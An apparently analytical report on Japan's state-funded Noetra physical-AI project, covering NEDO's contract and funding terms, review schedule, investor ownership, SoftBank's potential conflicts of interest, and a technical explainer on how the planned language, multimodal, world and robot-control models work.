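Because this is commissioned research, NEDO pays all the costs it accepts as necessary. GENIAC's 2026 call for robot models offered only a subsidy, and METI's slides on its AI and chip programmes show a subsidy rate of two thirds for the wider research scheme that includes GENIAC. At that rate, a project of Noetra's size would have needed about 129 billion yen from its backers in the first year alone. Noetra's 44 investors had put in only about 1 billion yen by November, Global Times reported, citing Nikkei Asia. That is an average of about 23 million yen each.

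NEDO's special contract terms, dated 15 May 2026, cover the purchase or rental of machines, construction work, wages, electricity, travel and outside services. Noetra can also use the money to pay subcontractors and joint research partners, but these payments should normally stay below half of the contract's value. NEDO normally adds 10% for overheads, although the terms allow a lower rate. At 10%, buying chips worth 100 billion yen would add 10 billion yen for overheads.

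In its basic plan, NEDO justifies full payment by citing the uncertain demand for a Japanese model and the initial cost of GPUs. It also says the model is meant to support Japanese industry as a whole.

The cost of GPUs would justify a large subsidy or a loan as well as full payment. The better argument for full payment is that NEDO wants many companies to use the model, including competitors of Noetra's investors. Investors that cannot keep the benefits to themselves have little reason to pay much of the cost. But companies with so little of their own money at risk also have less reason to question the spending.

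### Who owns the chips and the model?

NEDO will own most of the equipment that Noetra buys with the money. The application guidelines give it ownership of any asset that costs at least 500,000 yen and has a statutory useful life of a year or more. AIST, as a national research institute, normally keeps what it buys. NEDO and the contractors are to agree during the project what will happen to NEDO's equipment afterwards.

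If the project ended early, the state could therefore give the chips to another team or sell them. They would probably lose value quickly, as AI chips do when faster ones appear, and any money Noetra had spent renting computers would be gone.

NEDO will also own the intellectual property from the development track. Companies that do publicly funded research in Japan can usually keep the rights to their inventions, under a rule modelled on the American Bayh-Dole Act. NEDO has excluded Noetra from this rule so that no single company controls the model's commercial use. Noetra must hand over patents, rights in software and databases, and manuals free of charge, along with any know-how that NEDO designates. The contract terms do not name model weights, but NEDO makes clear in the guidelines that it intends to hold the rights to the model. The usual rule still applies to AIST's exploratory track.

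One clause could limit how widely the intellectual property is used. Noetra, or a company it names, can apply for a "priority" licence to a piece of that property, which prevents NEDO from licensing the same piece to anyone else except companies that already have a licence. The priority licence normally lasts up to five years, but NEDO can extend it if the holder needs longer to recover an investment.

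NEDO grants an exclusive licence only if the applicant's plan would benefit the national economy, and it can refuse an application if it explains why. It would presumably refuse an exclusive licence for the model itself, which would defeat the purpose of the programme, but one for a minor software tool would do little harm.

### How much would the state have spent if it stopped early?

If the total rose from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion yen and the state paid all of it, the annual average for the four years after fiscal 2026 would rise from about 153 billion yen to about 353 billion.

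| Project stops at the end of | Spent so far, if the total is 1 trillion yen | Spent so far, if the total is 1.8 trillion yen |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 387 billion (39%) | 387 billion (22%) |
| Fiscal 2027 | 540 billion (54%) | 740 billion (41%) |
| Fiscal 2028 | 694 billion (69%) | 1,094 billion (61%) |
| Fiscal 2029 | 847 billion (85%) | 1,447 billion (80%) |
| Fiscal 2030 | 1,000 billion | 1,800 billion |

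Under the original estimate, Noetra and AIST would together have received up to 387 billion yen if the project stopped after one year, and about 694 billion yen if it stopped after three. The actual amounts would be slightly lower because NEDO capped first-year proposals at 383.4 billion yen. Under the new estimate, three years would cost more than the government originally expected to spend in five.

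The even split of the later money in the table is an assumption. NEDO asked applicants to propose a provisional five-year total and divide it among the years. Noetra and AIST must have submitted such a plan, but NEDO's summary of their proposal does not include it.

In *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来*, the Chinese financial journalist 李 described the 1 trillion yen as closer to a ceiling than a final amount, but the guidelines set no limit on the five-year total and let NEDO raise the budget as well as cut it.

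The government had not publicly agreed to pay the extra 800 billion yen when Nikkei Asia reported the new estimate. Nikkei attributed the increase to higher memory prices and a weaker yen, and reported a view that the first estimate had been too optimistic. Kazuo Hiyane of the Mitsubishi Research Institute, quoted by Global Times, said Noetra would have to buy fewer GPUs if the government kept to 1 trillion yen.

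### Why is the first year so large?

GPU costs are the likely explanation, but the timetable complicates this. According to Japan Industry News, Noetra will start building its own computing infrastructure in April 2027, the first month of fiscal 2027, and expects to have it running by June 2028. It also plans to use computers that other companies operate in Japan.

The first year's money could pay for rented computers, wages and early payments on chips. METI's budget slides give only a single figure for the year, so it is unclear how much is for GPUs or how the money is split between Noetra and AIST. The split could still become public, because the guidelines let NEDO disclose a contract's value if someone asks.

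The contractors would also have little time to spend the money. NEDO planned to sign the contract in late August 2026, which would leave about seven months of fiscal 2026. As a rule, it accepts only costs that both arise and are paid during the contract period. Spending 383.4 billion yen by the end of March would mean spending almost 55 billion yen a month. A new company without its own data centre could hardly do that unless it paid for a large number of chips in advance.

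Noetra and AIST can probably spend some of the money in a later fiscal year. Their first contract is due to run until March 2028, so the cost rules would not stop Noetra from buying chips in fiscal 2027. Japanese agencies such as NEDO can usually carry unspent operating grants into the next year, but neither the guidelines nor the contract terms specify whether NEDO will do so here. If it does, the 387.3 billion yen is better seen as funding for the first two years, mainly for equipment, and spending would be more even than the budget suggests.

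### Who reviews the project, and how often?

METI and NEDO describe the reviews differently. In its April document, METI plans quarterly check-ins and six-monthly stage-gate reviews, both with experts who follow AI development worldwide. The check-ins cover progress and risks and allow small changes of direction. The stage-gate reviews assess whether the results justify the investment. One of the two stage-gate reviews each year is used to approve the next year's budget request, and the other to approve the release of the money.

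NEDO promises only one stage-gate review a year, starting in fiscal 2026. Its committee of outside experts will test the performance of the models Noetra releases and compare it with developments elsewhere. The committee can then change the targets or recommend more work, and it decides whether the project should continue. The two schedules are consistent if NEDO's yearly review is one of METI's half-yearly reviews, but neither body says whether it is.

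When NEDO sets or changes targets, it must take into account the conclusions of a governing board run by METI. A NEDO technical committee advises on whether the plan and the team are good enough to meet those targets. NEDO plans a full interim evaluation in fiscal 2028 and a final one in fiscal 2030, though it may move these dates.

This gives METI a lot of influence over a project it designed and funds. The ministry needs some flexibility because a benchmark from early 2026 could be too easy or irrelevant by 2028, but it could also use that flexibility to lower a target that Noetra was about to miss. METI's promise to publish the results of stage-gate reviews, apart from confidential details, is therefore probably the most useful protection for taxpayers.

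NEDO can also stop the funding for reasons unrelated to progress. It can cancel the contract if a contractor breaks export control law. If funds are misused, it can demand money back and suspend new contracts for up to three years. It can also cut or cancel an award if the same researchers receive public money twice for essentially the same work. Noetra will need to be careful about this last rule because Preferred Networks and SoftBank Corp.'s subsidiary SB Intuitions also have GENIAC robot projects.

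### What do the reviewers measure?

METI set firm numbers for the quantity of work, but not for its quality.

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Models with released weights | At least one in each fiscal year from 2026 to 2030 |
| Papers accepted at major conferences | 30 in fiscal 2026 and 60 in fiscal 2028 |
| Model performance, including energy efficiency | Benchmarks and levels to be set later |
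| Related investment by the contractors | Amount to be set later |

Noetra must release its models, so a complete failure to deliver would be visible, but it could meet this requirement with a poor model. METI also has a target for how many companies use the models, but it applies only in fiscal 2030, too late to guide a decision to stop funding.

The papers must come from joint research and appear at conferences such as NeurIPS (machine learning), CVPR (computer vision), ACL (language processing) and ICRA (robotics). METI expects three papers from each research theme, which implies ten themes in fiscal 2026 and 20 in fiscal 2028. The first target of 30 papers looks very demanding, because the project's contract was due to start in late August and conferences usually take months to review papers. The researchers would need 30 successful results within a few months, though they may meet the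 target partly with work that AIST or its partners had already begun. The papers will show whether the research is good, but not whether a factory can use the model.

The performance benchmarks matter most, and METI did not set them in April. It left the fiscal 2026 level to the selection committee and the fiscal 2028 level to the governing board and the stage-gate committee. NEDO said there is no established measure yet for models that combine several kinds of data, so it expects to start with common tests of knowledge and reasoning and review the choice every year. NEDO's summary of the winning proposal, published with the selection, contains no benchmark scores, so outsiders cannot yet tell what result would count as a failure.

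The lack of a target for private investment is harder to excuse, because METI could have decided how much the companies should contribute without waiting for better AI tests. METI wants the programme to attract private money and plans to measure the total in fiscal 2026, 2028 and 2030. The investors have put in about 1 billion yen so far, so almost any serious target would have put pressure on them to contribute more.

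### What has happened since the selection?

METI filed its fiscal 2027 budget request on 31 August 2026. The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026) reports a total of 7.8 trillion yen. Eleven days earlier, Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* reported a planned total of 7.7268 trillion yen, about 2.5 times the previous request.

Part of the increase comes from a change in the budget process. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets, which the government adds during the year, so METI included costs that it would usually have requested later. METI also planned to seek 4,525 billion yen under a new strategic investment category with no preset limit, including 1,434.2 billion yen for physical AI, chip production and other purposes.

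Jiji Press does not give a separate figure for Noetra's project. The earlier average of 153 billion yen would be about 11% of the 1,434.2 billion yen. The average under the new cost estimate, 353 billion yen, would be about a quarter, which could leave noticeably less for chip factories and the other uses. The cabinet usually approves a draft budget in late December, and parliament then votes on it before the fiscal year begins in April.

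The timing of the request also weakened the first planned check. Under METI's scheme, experts approve each year's request based on half a year's results. But METI filed this request about when NEDO planned to sign the first contract, so the experts could have judged little more than the proposal. Neither METI nor NEDO seems to have published the result of a check-in or stage-gate review by early December. This doesn't yet break a promise, since NEDO could hold its first yearly review as late as March 2027.

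### Could the reviews end a project with 44 corporate backers?

NEDO can end the project after a poor review, a budget cut or a change in government policy, and the 44 investors have no guarantee of the full trillion yen. If it did, they would lose little of their own money. A company with a stake of some tens of millions of yen has much less reason to fight a cancellation than one that has paid for half a data centre. NEDO will own the chips and the model, so it could keep both and replace the team.

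Stopping the project would hurt the government politically more than it would hurt the companies financially. The government chose a single team and made physical AI a central part of its growth strategy, so cancelling Noetra would leave it without a national model for robots. The investors include some of Japan's best-known companies, which could argue that the project only needs more time or chips. METI would also have to admit that its own design had failed. Changing the targets, replacing managers or reducing the budget would be easier, and the rules allow all three.

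The schedule makes it harder to reach a clear decision on whether to stop the funding. At the first yearly review, the experts will have only a few months of work and perhaps one model to judge. The best opportunity to stop comes in March 2028, when the first contract ends and NEDO has to decide whether to offer another. By then the state could have spent about 540 billion yen, according to the original estimate. But the new data centre will still be about three months from opening, so Noetra could reasonably say that nobody had yet seen what it could do with its own computers.

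The interim evaluation in fiscal 2028 could take place after the data centre opens, but about 69% of the original trillion yen might be spent by the end of that year. The reviewers could still block the remaining 306 billion yen. They would be more likely to do so if, before the contract renewal, METI and NEDO published a minimum performance level and the scores of the foreign open models that Japanese companies could use instead.

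## Who owns and runs Noetra?

SoftBank Corp., Sony Group, NEC and Honda led the founding of Noetra, originally named Japan AI Foundation Model Development, in the first half of 2026. Accounts of the exact date differ. *What Is "Noetra," the 44-Company Alliance Led by SoftBank?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the company, suggests that the registration, first investments and change of name probably happened at different times. The company had its present name by 30 June, when METI announced the selection.

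The technology blogger 今泉 (2026) writes in *【ジェンスン・フアン×赤澤経産相】日本のフィジカルAIを背負って立つNoetra（ノエトラ）とは何をする会社なのか？* that few people outside the participating organisations knew of Noetra before its launch event in July. Prime Minister Takaichi sent a video greeting to the event, and Akazawa, the industry minister, attended. Nvidia will supply Noetra's chips.

### Four core members and 40 smaller investors

Each of the four core members owns more than 10% of Noetra, as Jiji Press reported in April and Hamamoto repeated in July, citing the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. The companies have not published the exact stakes. If all shares carry equal votes, the four together have more than 40% of the votes, which is enough under Japanese company law to block a merger or a change to Noetra's articles of incorporation. No single company is known to have a majority, so "SoftBank-led" refers to SoftBank Corp.'s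 part in setting up and managing Noetra.

Noetra and its core members said in a joint statement on 16 July that the company has 44 investors, including the core members. The statement names 42 of them. The table groups the 38 named investors that are not core members by main business.

| Industry | Investors |
|---|---|
| Robots, machine tools and factory automation | DMG Mori, Fanuc, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Okuma, Omron, Yamazaki Mazak, Yaskawa Electric |
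| Electronics and other equipment | Daikin, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, Murata Manufacturing, Oki Electric, Sharp, Shimadzu, Tokyo Electron, Toshiba |
| Steel, chemicals, drugs and printing | Asahi Kasei, Daiichi Sankyo, JFE Steel, Kobe Steel, Nippon Steel, Toppan |
| AI, IT, online services and telecoms | Fujitsu, KDDI Research, Matsuo Institute, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Sakana AI |
| Banks and insurers | Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance, Mizuho Bank, MUFG Bank, Nippon Life, Sumitomo Life, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation |
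| Construction, energy and logistics | Daiwa House, JERA, Kajima, SG Holdings |

More than half of these 38 are manufacturers. They include Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, which make industrial robots and could supply data and put the model into their products. Honda is the only carmaker on the list, although Toyota, Japan's largest, could be one of the two investors that the statement does not name.

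Press reports put the smaller stakes at tens of millions of yen each, but this can hardly be true of all of them if the 44 investors have contributed only about 1 billion yen in total, as Nikkei Asia reported in November 2026. The four core members' stakes would then be worth at least 100 million yen each, leaving at most 600 million yen for the other 40 investors, or about 15 million each on average. That is very little for a steelmaker or a bank to pay to follow the project from the inside.

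NEDO will own most of the equipment and the rights to the model, so Noetra's shareholders will own less than they would in an ordinary technology company. They will influence Noetra mainly by choosing managers, supplying engineers and deciding how it works from day to day.

### Hironobu Tamba and the "last chance"

Noetra's president and chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, spent years developing large language models at SoftBank. He probably still works there, though reports conflict. *Robot AI company Noetra is 'last chance' for Japan, CEO says* (Okasaka), which is based on Reuters' own interview with him, describes him as "also an executive at SoftBank". Three weeks earlier, Asia Times had called him a senior executive officer of SoftBank Corp. *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (Stan, 2026) says he had left SoftBank, but it is based on the same Reuters interview.

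In the interview, published on 22 July, Tamba said that Noetra had brought together the people who had been working on AI in Japan, and added, "Honestly, I think this may be our last chance." He seems to mean that Japan has a limited number of people who can build such a model, and that if they fail together despite this much public money, the country would struggle to assemble a better team or persuade taxpayers to fund one.

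This is more cautious than Stan's version, in which Noetra is a last chance for Japan "to matter in the coming wave". The argument is also convenient for the head of a project that NEDO can stop, because reviewers may hesitate to end what they see as the country's last attempt. If Noetra failed, its engineers would keep what they had learned, and several investors are still developing AI separately. But Japan might well have a harder time catching up later, since foreign developers will keep advancing.

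### Who does the work?

Most of Noetra's researchers are on loan from its investors and AIST. The joint statement does not give their number or identify a head of research.

Preferred Networks has a larger role than its minority stake suggests. 今泉 calls it the project's technology provider. The company has built its own language model, PLaMo, and has worked on industrial projects, including robots, for 12 years. This experience should help Noetra connect a general model to real machines.

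SoftBank Corp. is assigning people who developed its language model, Sarashina, to Noetra. AIST will connect Noetra with researchers at 13 institutions, including the Institute of Science Tokyo, Oxford and Cambridge, according to 蕃新聞. They will work on five themes, among them video generation and cooperation between people and robots.

Borrowing engineers lets a new company start quickly without having to outbid its own shareholders for staff. But engineers on loan normally remain employees of the company that sent them. Their careers depend on that company, and it may want its best people back when one of its own products runs late. Noetra plans to work until 2031, so it will need enough permanent staff to preserve what the first group learns.

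### What do the core members bring and want?

In April, SiliconANGLE, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that SoftBank and NEC would develop the model, Honda would use it first in self-driving vehicles, and Sony's interest was in robotics. The chief executives' comments in the joint statement broadly fit this division of roles.

NEC makes the strongest claim to technical experience. Its president, Takayuki Morita, says NEC is one of the few Japanese companies that can build a foundation model from scratch and also install and run the finished system. NEC wants to build specialised models on top of Noetra's and sell services that use them. Morita also cites economic security as a reason to have more Japanese models to choose from.

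Honda offers knowledge from decades of manufacturing, but its president, Toshihiro Mibe, does not promise that the company will build any part of the model. He hopes to use the project's results in vehicles and robots.

Sony is the least specific about what it will contribute. Its president, Hiroki Totoki, talks mainly about what Sony expects to learn and plans to apply to entertainment and semiconductors. Semiconductors are the closer fit with physical AI, because Sony makes image sensors, the chips that cameras and robots use to capture images.

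SoftBank Corp. will provide "AI infrastructure and other resources". Its president, Junichi Miyakawa, argues that industrial data will be a key source of competitive strength and that companies need a way to use it securely within Japan. SoftBank Corp. runs data centres in Japan, so it would benefit if companies used their data there. It expects revenue from its cloud and AI business to grow by about 30% a year from 255.8 billion yen in fiscal 2025, according to SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026). Most of the increase up to fiscal 2027 should come from AI infrastructure.

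### SoftBank's business with OpenAI

SoftBank Corp. is a founder and core shareholder of Noetra, supplied its president, and has promised it engineers and infrastructure. SoftBank Corp. also works with its parent to sell the products of OpenAI, although Noetra is supposed to make Japan less dependent on foreign developers such as OpenAI.

SoftBank Group agreed in February 2025 to pay OpenAI 3 billion dollars a year (about 450 billion yen at the time) to use its technology throughout the group, according to SoftBank Group's *OpenAIおよびソフトバンクグループが提携し、企業用最先端AIを開発・販売することに合意* (2025). That annual payment is more than the state budgeted for the first year of Noetra and AIST's project.

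The two SoftBank companies and OpenAI launched a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, that November. OpenAI owns half (SoftBank Group, 2025). The other half belongs to a holding company owned 51% by SoftBank Corp. and 49% by SoftBank Group, so SoftBank Corp.'s share of the venture is about a quarter. The venture's main product, Crystal intelligence, combines OpenAI's business tools with help installing them.

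In its May 2026 *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing*, SoftBank Corp. named Crystal intelligence as a key part of its plan to double cloud and AI revenue. On 16 June, two weeks before Noetra's selection, the SoftBank group announced a related security service called Patching as a Service. It uses OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of companies that support critical infrastructure (SoftBank, 2026). SoftBank Corp. made it available to 3,000 companies in July.

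The parent, SoftBank Group, has far more money at stake in OpenAI. It had invested 34.6 billion dollars by the end of fiscal 2025 and valued the holding at 79.6 billion, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. That valuation is about 13 trillion yen at July's exchange rate, or 13 times the original estimate for the whole Noetra programme. SoftBank Group committed a further 30 billion dollars in February 2026. *Japanese tech company SoftBank Group sees profit drop despite AI investments* (Kageyama, 2026) reported that the group had put in another 20 billion by August and was planning more. The 20 billion was presumably part of the February commitment. According to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026), the group's results showed a growing reliance on OpenAI, because gains on that stake outweighed weak returns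 elsewhere.

### Could SoftBank's interests conflict with Noetra's?

Noetra's first model is the most likely source of competition between the two businesses, because Noetra wants it to be the core of AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. A Japanese company that wants office agents could then choose between Crystal intelligence and a product based on Noetra's model. SoftBank Corp. has a clear interest in Crystal intelligence, so it might prefer Noetra to put little effort into office software.

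That preference would do limited harm, because the programme is mainly about robots and factories. According to Asia Times, Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI or other developers of advanced general-purpose models. But robots also need language and reasoning, and a weak first model would be a poor basis for later ones.

SoftBank's public arguments are also hard to reconcile. Tamba warns Japanese manufacturers that a foreign government could cut off the AI that runs their production lines, while his colleagues sell an OpenAI-based security service to companies that support critical infrastructure. Losing a tool that finds security flaws would be serious, but it would not immediately stop a factory, so the same customer could reasonably buy the American service now and still want a Japanese model for its machines.

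SoftBank Corp. also has a reason to want Noetra to succeed. It would need another model to offer its customers if the US government restricted OpenAI's exports, as it briefly restricted Anthropic's in June. Its data centres can earn money whichever model they run. SoftBank Corp. could not easily suppress a successful Japanese model, because NEDO will own the rights and the other core members want to use it.

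### Does Noetra pay SoftBank for computing?

Neither company seems to have disclosed whether SoftBank Corp. earns income from Noetra. Until its own computers open in June 2028, Noetra will use machines operated by providers in Japan. The joint statement does not name them, but Miyakawa's promise of infrastructure suggests that SoftBank Corp. could be one. Hamamoto reports that SoftBank acquired the building in Sakai, near Osaka, where Noetra's own chips are expected to go, so SoftBank could also earn income from rent and electricity.

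Noetra can use programme money to rent machines, so some of the public funding could reach SoftBank Corp. SoftBank Corp. aims for a gross margin of at least 30% in its cloud and AI business, according to SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026). At a 30% margin, it would make a gross profit of 3 billion yen on every 10 billion yen of computing it sold to Noetra. It might instead charge only its costs, or count the computing as part of its contribution.

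Noetra has apparently not published rules for contracts with its shareholders. Japanese company law requires a director to get approval, normally from the board, before dealing with the company on someone else's behalf. This rule would apply if Tamba signed a contract for SoftBank Corp., but probably not if another SoftBank executive signed it. NEDO offers a better safeguard because it pays only the costs it accepts as necessary and could refuse an inflated bill. Outsiders could judge the prices if NEDO published Noetra's larger contracts with shareholders.

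### How does SoftBank answer?

Before Noetra existed, many people were already asking SoftBank Corp. to clarify its approach to AI, following the OpenAI agreement of February 2025. According to SoftBank's (2025) summary, Miyakawa replied that the company wanted to be "the best at utilizing AI" and to provide infrastructure. By this account, SoftBank Corp. is mainly a user and host of AI, and can work with several developers at once.

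SoftBank Corp. came closest to addressing the conflict at its results briefing on 4 August 2026, when someone asked how its own GPUs would be used differently from Noetra's. It answered that Noetra's 27,500 GPUs would belong to a government-owned computing system, while SoftBank's data centres would mainly provide SoftBank's own services. Those centres will mostly run finished models for customers, whereas Noetra's GPUs are for developing new ones.

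This is a reasonable answer about hardware from 2028. It does not settle who supplies the computers before then or on what terms, and the word "mainly" means SoftBank Corp. could still rent some of its own capacity to Noetra. It also does not address the competition for customers between Noetra's first model and Crystal intelligence.

### Investors that build their own models

Shareholders other than SoftBank Corp. also have rival products. Fujitsu develops its own language models, and Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, sells a service that coordinates models from other developers. Preferred Networks released a new version of PLaMo for business customers on 22 June, eight days before Noetra's selection. The new version reportedly costs less than half as much as comparable models from competitors such as OpenAI.

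Some of these companies have other ties to one another. NEC and Fujitsu are investors in Sakana AI, as is Nvidia. SoftBank and Yaskawa have had a separate partnership on physical AI since December 2025, according to Hamamoto. Preferred Networks is researching physical AI with Toyota. It also designs its own AI chips, although Noetra plans to build its computing system with Nvidia chips.

Such ties are hard to avoid because Japan has few experienced developers, and a rule against them would have excluded most of the people Noetra needs. NEDO's ownership of the intellectual property makes it less likely that one investor will take the model for itself, but engineers will still take what they learned back to their employers. This may help the government, which wants the skills to spread, but the companies lending engineers to Noetra could also use that knowledge to improve competing products.

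## What is Noetra supposed to build?

Noetra plans to start with a language model that reasons well in Japanese, then add images, video and audio, and finish with a model that understands how objects behave in physical space. The table compares the plan in the joint statement Honda published with the targets in NEDO's basic plan.

| Noetra's model | Noetra's date | NEDO's requirement |
|---|---|---|
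| Reasoning model for Japanese text and AI agents | In phases from fiscal 2026 | No separate deadline |
| "Omni-modal" model for text, images, video and audio | By fiscal 2028 | By March 2029: recognise and reason about these kinds of data, and generate training data for other models |
| "Real-world Native AI" | Fiscal 2030 | By March 2031: also reason about physical properties and real spaces |

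The dates match, because fiscal 2028 ends in March 2029 and fiscal 2030 ends in March 2031, but the content differs slightly. NEDO wants the 2029 model to produce synthetic data (artificial examples for training other models), a goal that is absent from the companies' statement. NEDO also requires Noetra to develop the final model, while the companies promise only to "pursue the realization" of real-world native AI.

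NEDO set the 2029 target so that Japanese developers could already use that model while Noetra worked on the final one.

### From fiscal 2026: a model that reasons in Japanese

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few Japanese characters. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each token in a huge amount of text from the ones before it. At every position, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually comes next.

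Suppose the text is "the cutter was worn, so the surface came out rough". A model that gave "rough" a 50% chance has an error of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has an error of 4.6. The training software works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. After trillions of tokens, the model has picked up grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because these help predict text.

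At this point the model can only continue a text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good answers, so that it does what a user asks. To improve its reasoning, they give it problems with answers that software can check, such as calculations or programming tasks. The model writes several step-by-step solutions to each problem, and further training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, it gets better at breaking a problem into parts and correcting its own mistakes. This method works less well for questions such as why a machine is vibrating, because the answer may not be known until a technician opens the machine.

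A milling machine can illustrate what each stage adds. Suppose its four-toothed cutter turns 100 times a second. The teeth hit the metal 400 times a second, so the machine vibrates strongly at 400 hertz. If one tooth wears faster than the others, every fourth hit is different, and a second vibration appears at 100 hertz.

A technician using the first model could type in these frequencies, the number of parts made since the last cutter change and the latest surface measurements. The model could infer that something irregular happens once per turn, then suggest a worn tooth or an off-centre cutter and a way to tell which it is. As the core of an AI agent, it could also search the maintenance log and order a replacement. But it could not read the vibration signal directly, so a person or another program would have to convert it to text first.

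Companies can already get this kind of help from the open models that METI wants Noetra's first model to match, so the first model is mainly a foundation for the later ones. Noetra also plans to work on agent skills, specialist knowledge, physical reasoning and safety, according to METI's report on a July workshop.

### Will the model have a trillion parameters?

In April, SiliconANGLE, drawing on Nikkei Asia's reporting, wrote that the companies would build a trillion-parameter model. Neither the joint statement nor NEDO's basic plan gives a size, so the figure is not an official target. It is also unclear which of the planned models it would describe.

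A trillion parameters at two bytes each would fill two terabytes, far more than the computer inside a typical robot can hold. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which saves computing but not storage. A model of this size would have to run in a data centre, and robots would need smaller models made from it.

### By fiscal 2028: images, video and audio

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The network processes only these vectors, so developers can add another kind of data by converting it into vectors of the same length.

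Software divides a photograph into small squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A component called an encoder turns each square into a vector, which serves as an image token. The network processes image and text tokens in one sequence and learns from captioned pictures how they relate. It could learn, for example, to connect the words "chipped edge" with the squares that show the damaged part of a cutter.

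Sound needs an extra step before encoding. A speech recording typically contains 16,000 measurements a second. Software cuts the recording into short, overlapping slices and calculates how strong each frequency is in each slice. An encoder then turns the results into tokens.

Video is a series of images, so even a short clip can produce many tokens. At 30 images a second and 196 tokens per image, ten seconds of video would produce 58,800 tokens. Keeping only two images a second would reduce this to 3,920 and require less computing, but the model could then miss a part that slips and settles again within half a second.

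Producing images or sound requires a component that turns the network's output back into pixels or a waveform. METI reported that Daisuke Okanohara, who leads Noetra's model development, described plans at the July workshop for both a "reasoning foundation model" and a "generative foundation model". The generative model is probably also meant to supply synthetic data and prepare for the final stage.

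In the milling example, the technician could now record the machine, photograph the cutter and ask aloud what was wrong, without having to describe the sound or the cutter in text. The model could detect the 100-hertz vibration in the recording and compare it with visible damage in the photograph.

A vibration sensor also produces a waveform, so the same method could work for its signals. But an encoder trained on speech is a poor substitute for one trained on machine signals. A recording made at 16,000 measurements a second captures frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz, and some signs of tool wear appear well above that. NEDO did not name vibration, force or temperature in its 2029 target, so a manufacturer that needs them may have to add its own encoder or wait for the final model.

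### By fiscal 2030: predicting what happens next

For the final stage, Noetra wants to build a world model, which predicts how a physical scene will change and how an action would affect it. Developers train such a model on video and sensor recordings. An encoder first compresses the sensor data at one moment into a description of the scene, called its state. The model then predicts the next state from the current state and an action:

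next state = *f*(current state, action)

The training software compares the prediction with what the recording shows next and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The model predicts further ahead by using its own prediction as the new starting point and repeating the calculation. Errors build up over these steps. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, 100 steps would have only a 37% chance of being error-free.

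Some world models generate a full video of the predicted future. Others predict only the compressed state, which takes less computation because they can ignore details such as reflections on the floor. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) describes Nvidia's open Cosmos models, now in version 3.5, as world models.

With a world model, the factory could compare continuing at full speed, slowing the cutter by 20%, and stopping to replace it before changing anything on the milling machine. For each option, the model would predict the temperature, the vibration and the surface quality of the next 50 parts. Planning software could then choose the cheapest option that kept the parts within tolerance.

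To predict well, the model needs recordings of what happened after different choices. A careful factory may always replace its cutters early, so its records would never show how a badly worn cutter behaves. The Japanese factories that METI counts on for good data may therefore have the least data on failures, unless they deliberately let tools wear out in tests.

METI plans to fill some gaps with new data. Its deputy director-general, Toshikazu Okuya, told the workshop that the ministry wanted to work with GENIAC on datasets about friction and touch. NEDO's *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／触覚‐動作統合に基づく環境適応型フィジカルAIの研究開発」公募説明資料* (2026), slides for a separate call for proposals on touch, explains that a robot relying on sight alone cannot work reliably because materials vary, objects slip or sit at the wrong angle, and conditions change over time. For example, a camera may not show that an oily cutter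 is about to slip from a gripper, but a pressure sensor in the gripper's finger could detect it.

The world model goes further than NEDO's basic plan requires. NEDO's final target is a model that reasons about physical properties and real spaces. The goal of prediction comes from the winning proposal, which NEDO summarises as aiming for AI that can recognise, reproduce and predict the real world. Noetra could therefore meet NEDO's target with a model that answers questions about a scene correctly but cannot simulate it reliably enough to control a machine.

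### How would a robot use the model?

Neither of NEDO's dated targets requires the model to move a robot. Developers would probably add this ability in a specialised model, usually a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Suppose a robot has to replace the worn cutter:

1. Cameras supply images, a person supplies the instruction "replace the worn cutter", and sensors in the robot's joints supply its current position.
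2. Encoders turn all of this into vectors, and the network combines them.
3. An output component produces target positions for each joint and the gripper, often for a short series of movements at once.
4. The robot carries out some or all of these movements, the cameras take new images, and the process starts again.

If the robot follows 50 commands a second and the model produces 25 at a time, the model has half a second to prepare the next 25. A very large model in a distant data centre could be too slow, which is another reason to make a smaller one that runs inside the factory.

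Developers often train VLA models by imitation. A person operates the robot by remote control while software records camera images and the matching movements, and the model learns to produce similar movements from similar images. A small mistake can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, and its next movement may then be worse. More varied demonstrations help, and so can a world model, which lets developers test movements in simulation before risking a real robot.

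AIST has worked on imitation learning since before Noetra existed. It runs a joint robotics laboratory, CNRS-AIST JRL, with the French research organisation CNRS. The laboratory has a project from April 2024 to March 2027 that combines models for language, images, sound and three-dimensional data to plan and control robot movements. The researchers are developing imitation methods for handling tasks that are difficult to program by hand.

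### Synthetic data and smaller models

Companies could use Noetra's model without putting it in a robot. METI counts two kinds of use in its evaluation: training a model on synthetic data that the foundation model produced, and building a specialised model on top of the foundation model.

Suppose the milling company has 5,000 recordings of normal cutting but only 40 of a badly worn cutter. A small model trained on these would see too few examples of wear to recognise it reliably. The company could proceed as follows:

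1. It sets aside some of the real recordings, including 10 of wear, for testing.
2. It adapts the foundation model to its machines with the remaining recordings.
3. It uses the adapted model to generate thousands of artificial recordings of wear, with different metals, speeds and background noise.
4. It trains a small model on the real and artificial recordings together.
5. It tests the small model only on the real recordings that it set aside.

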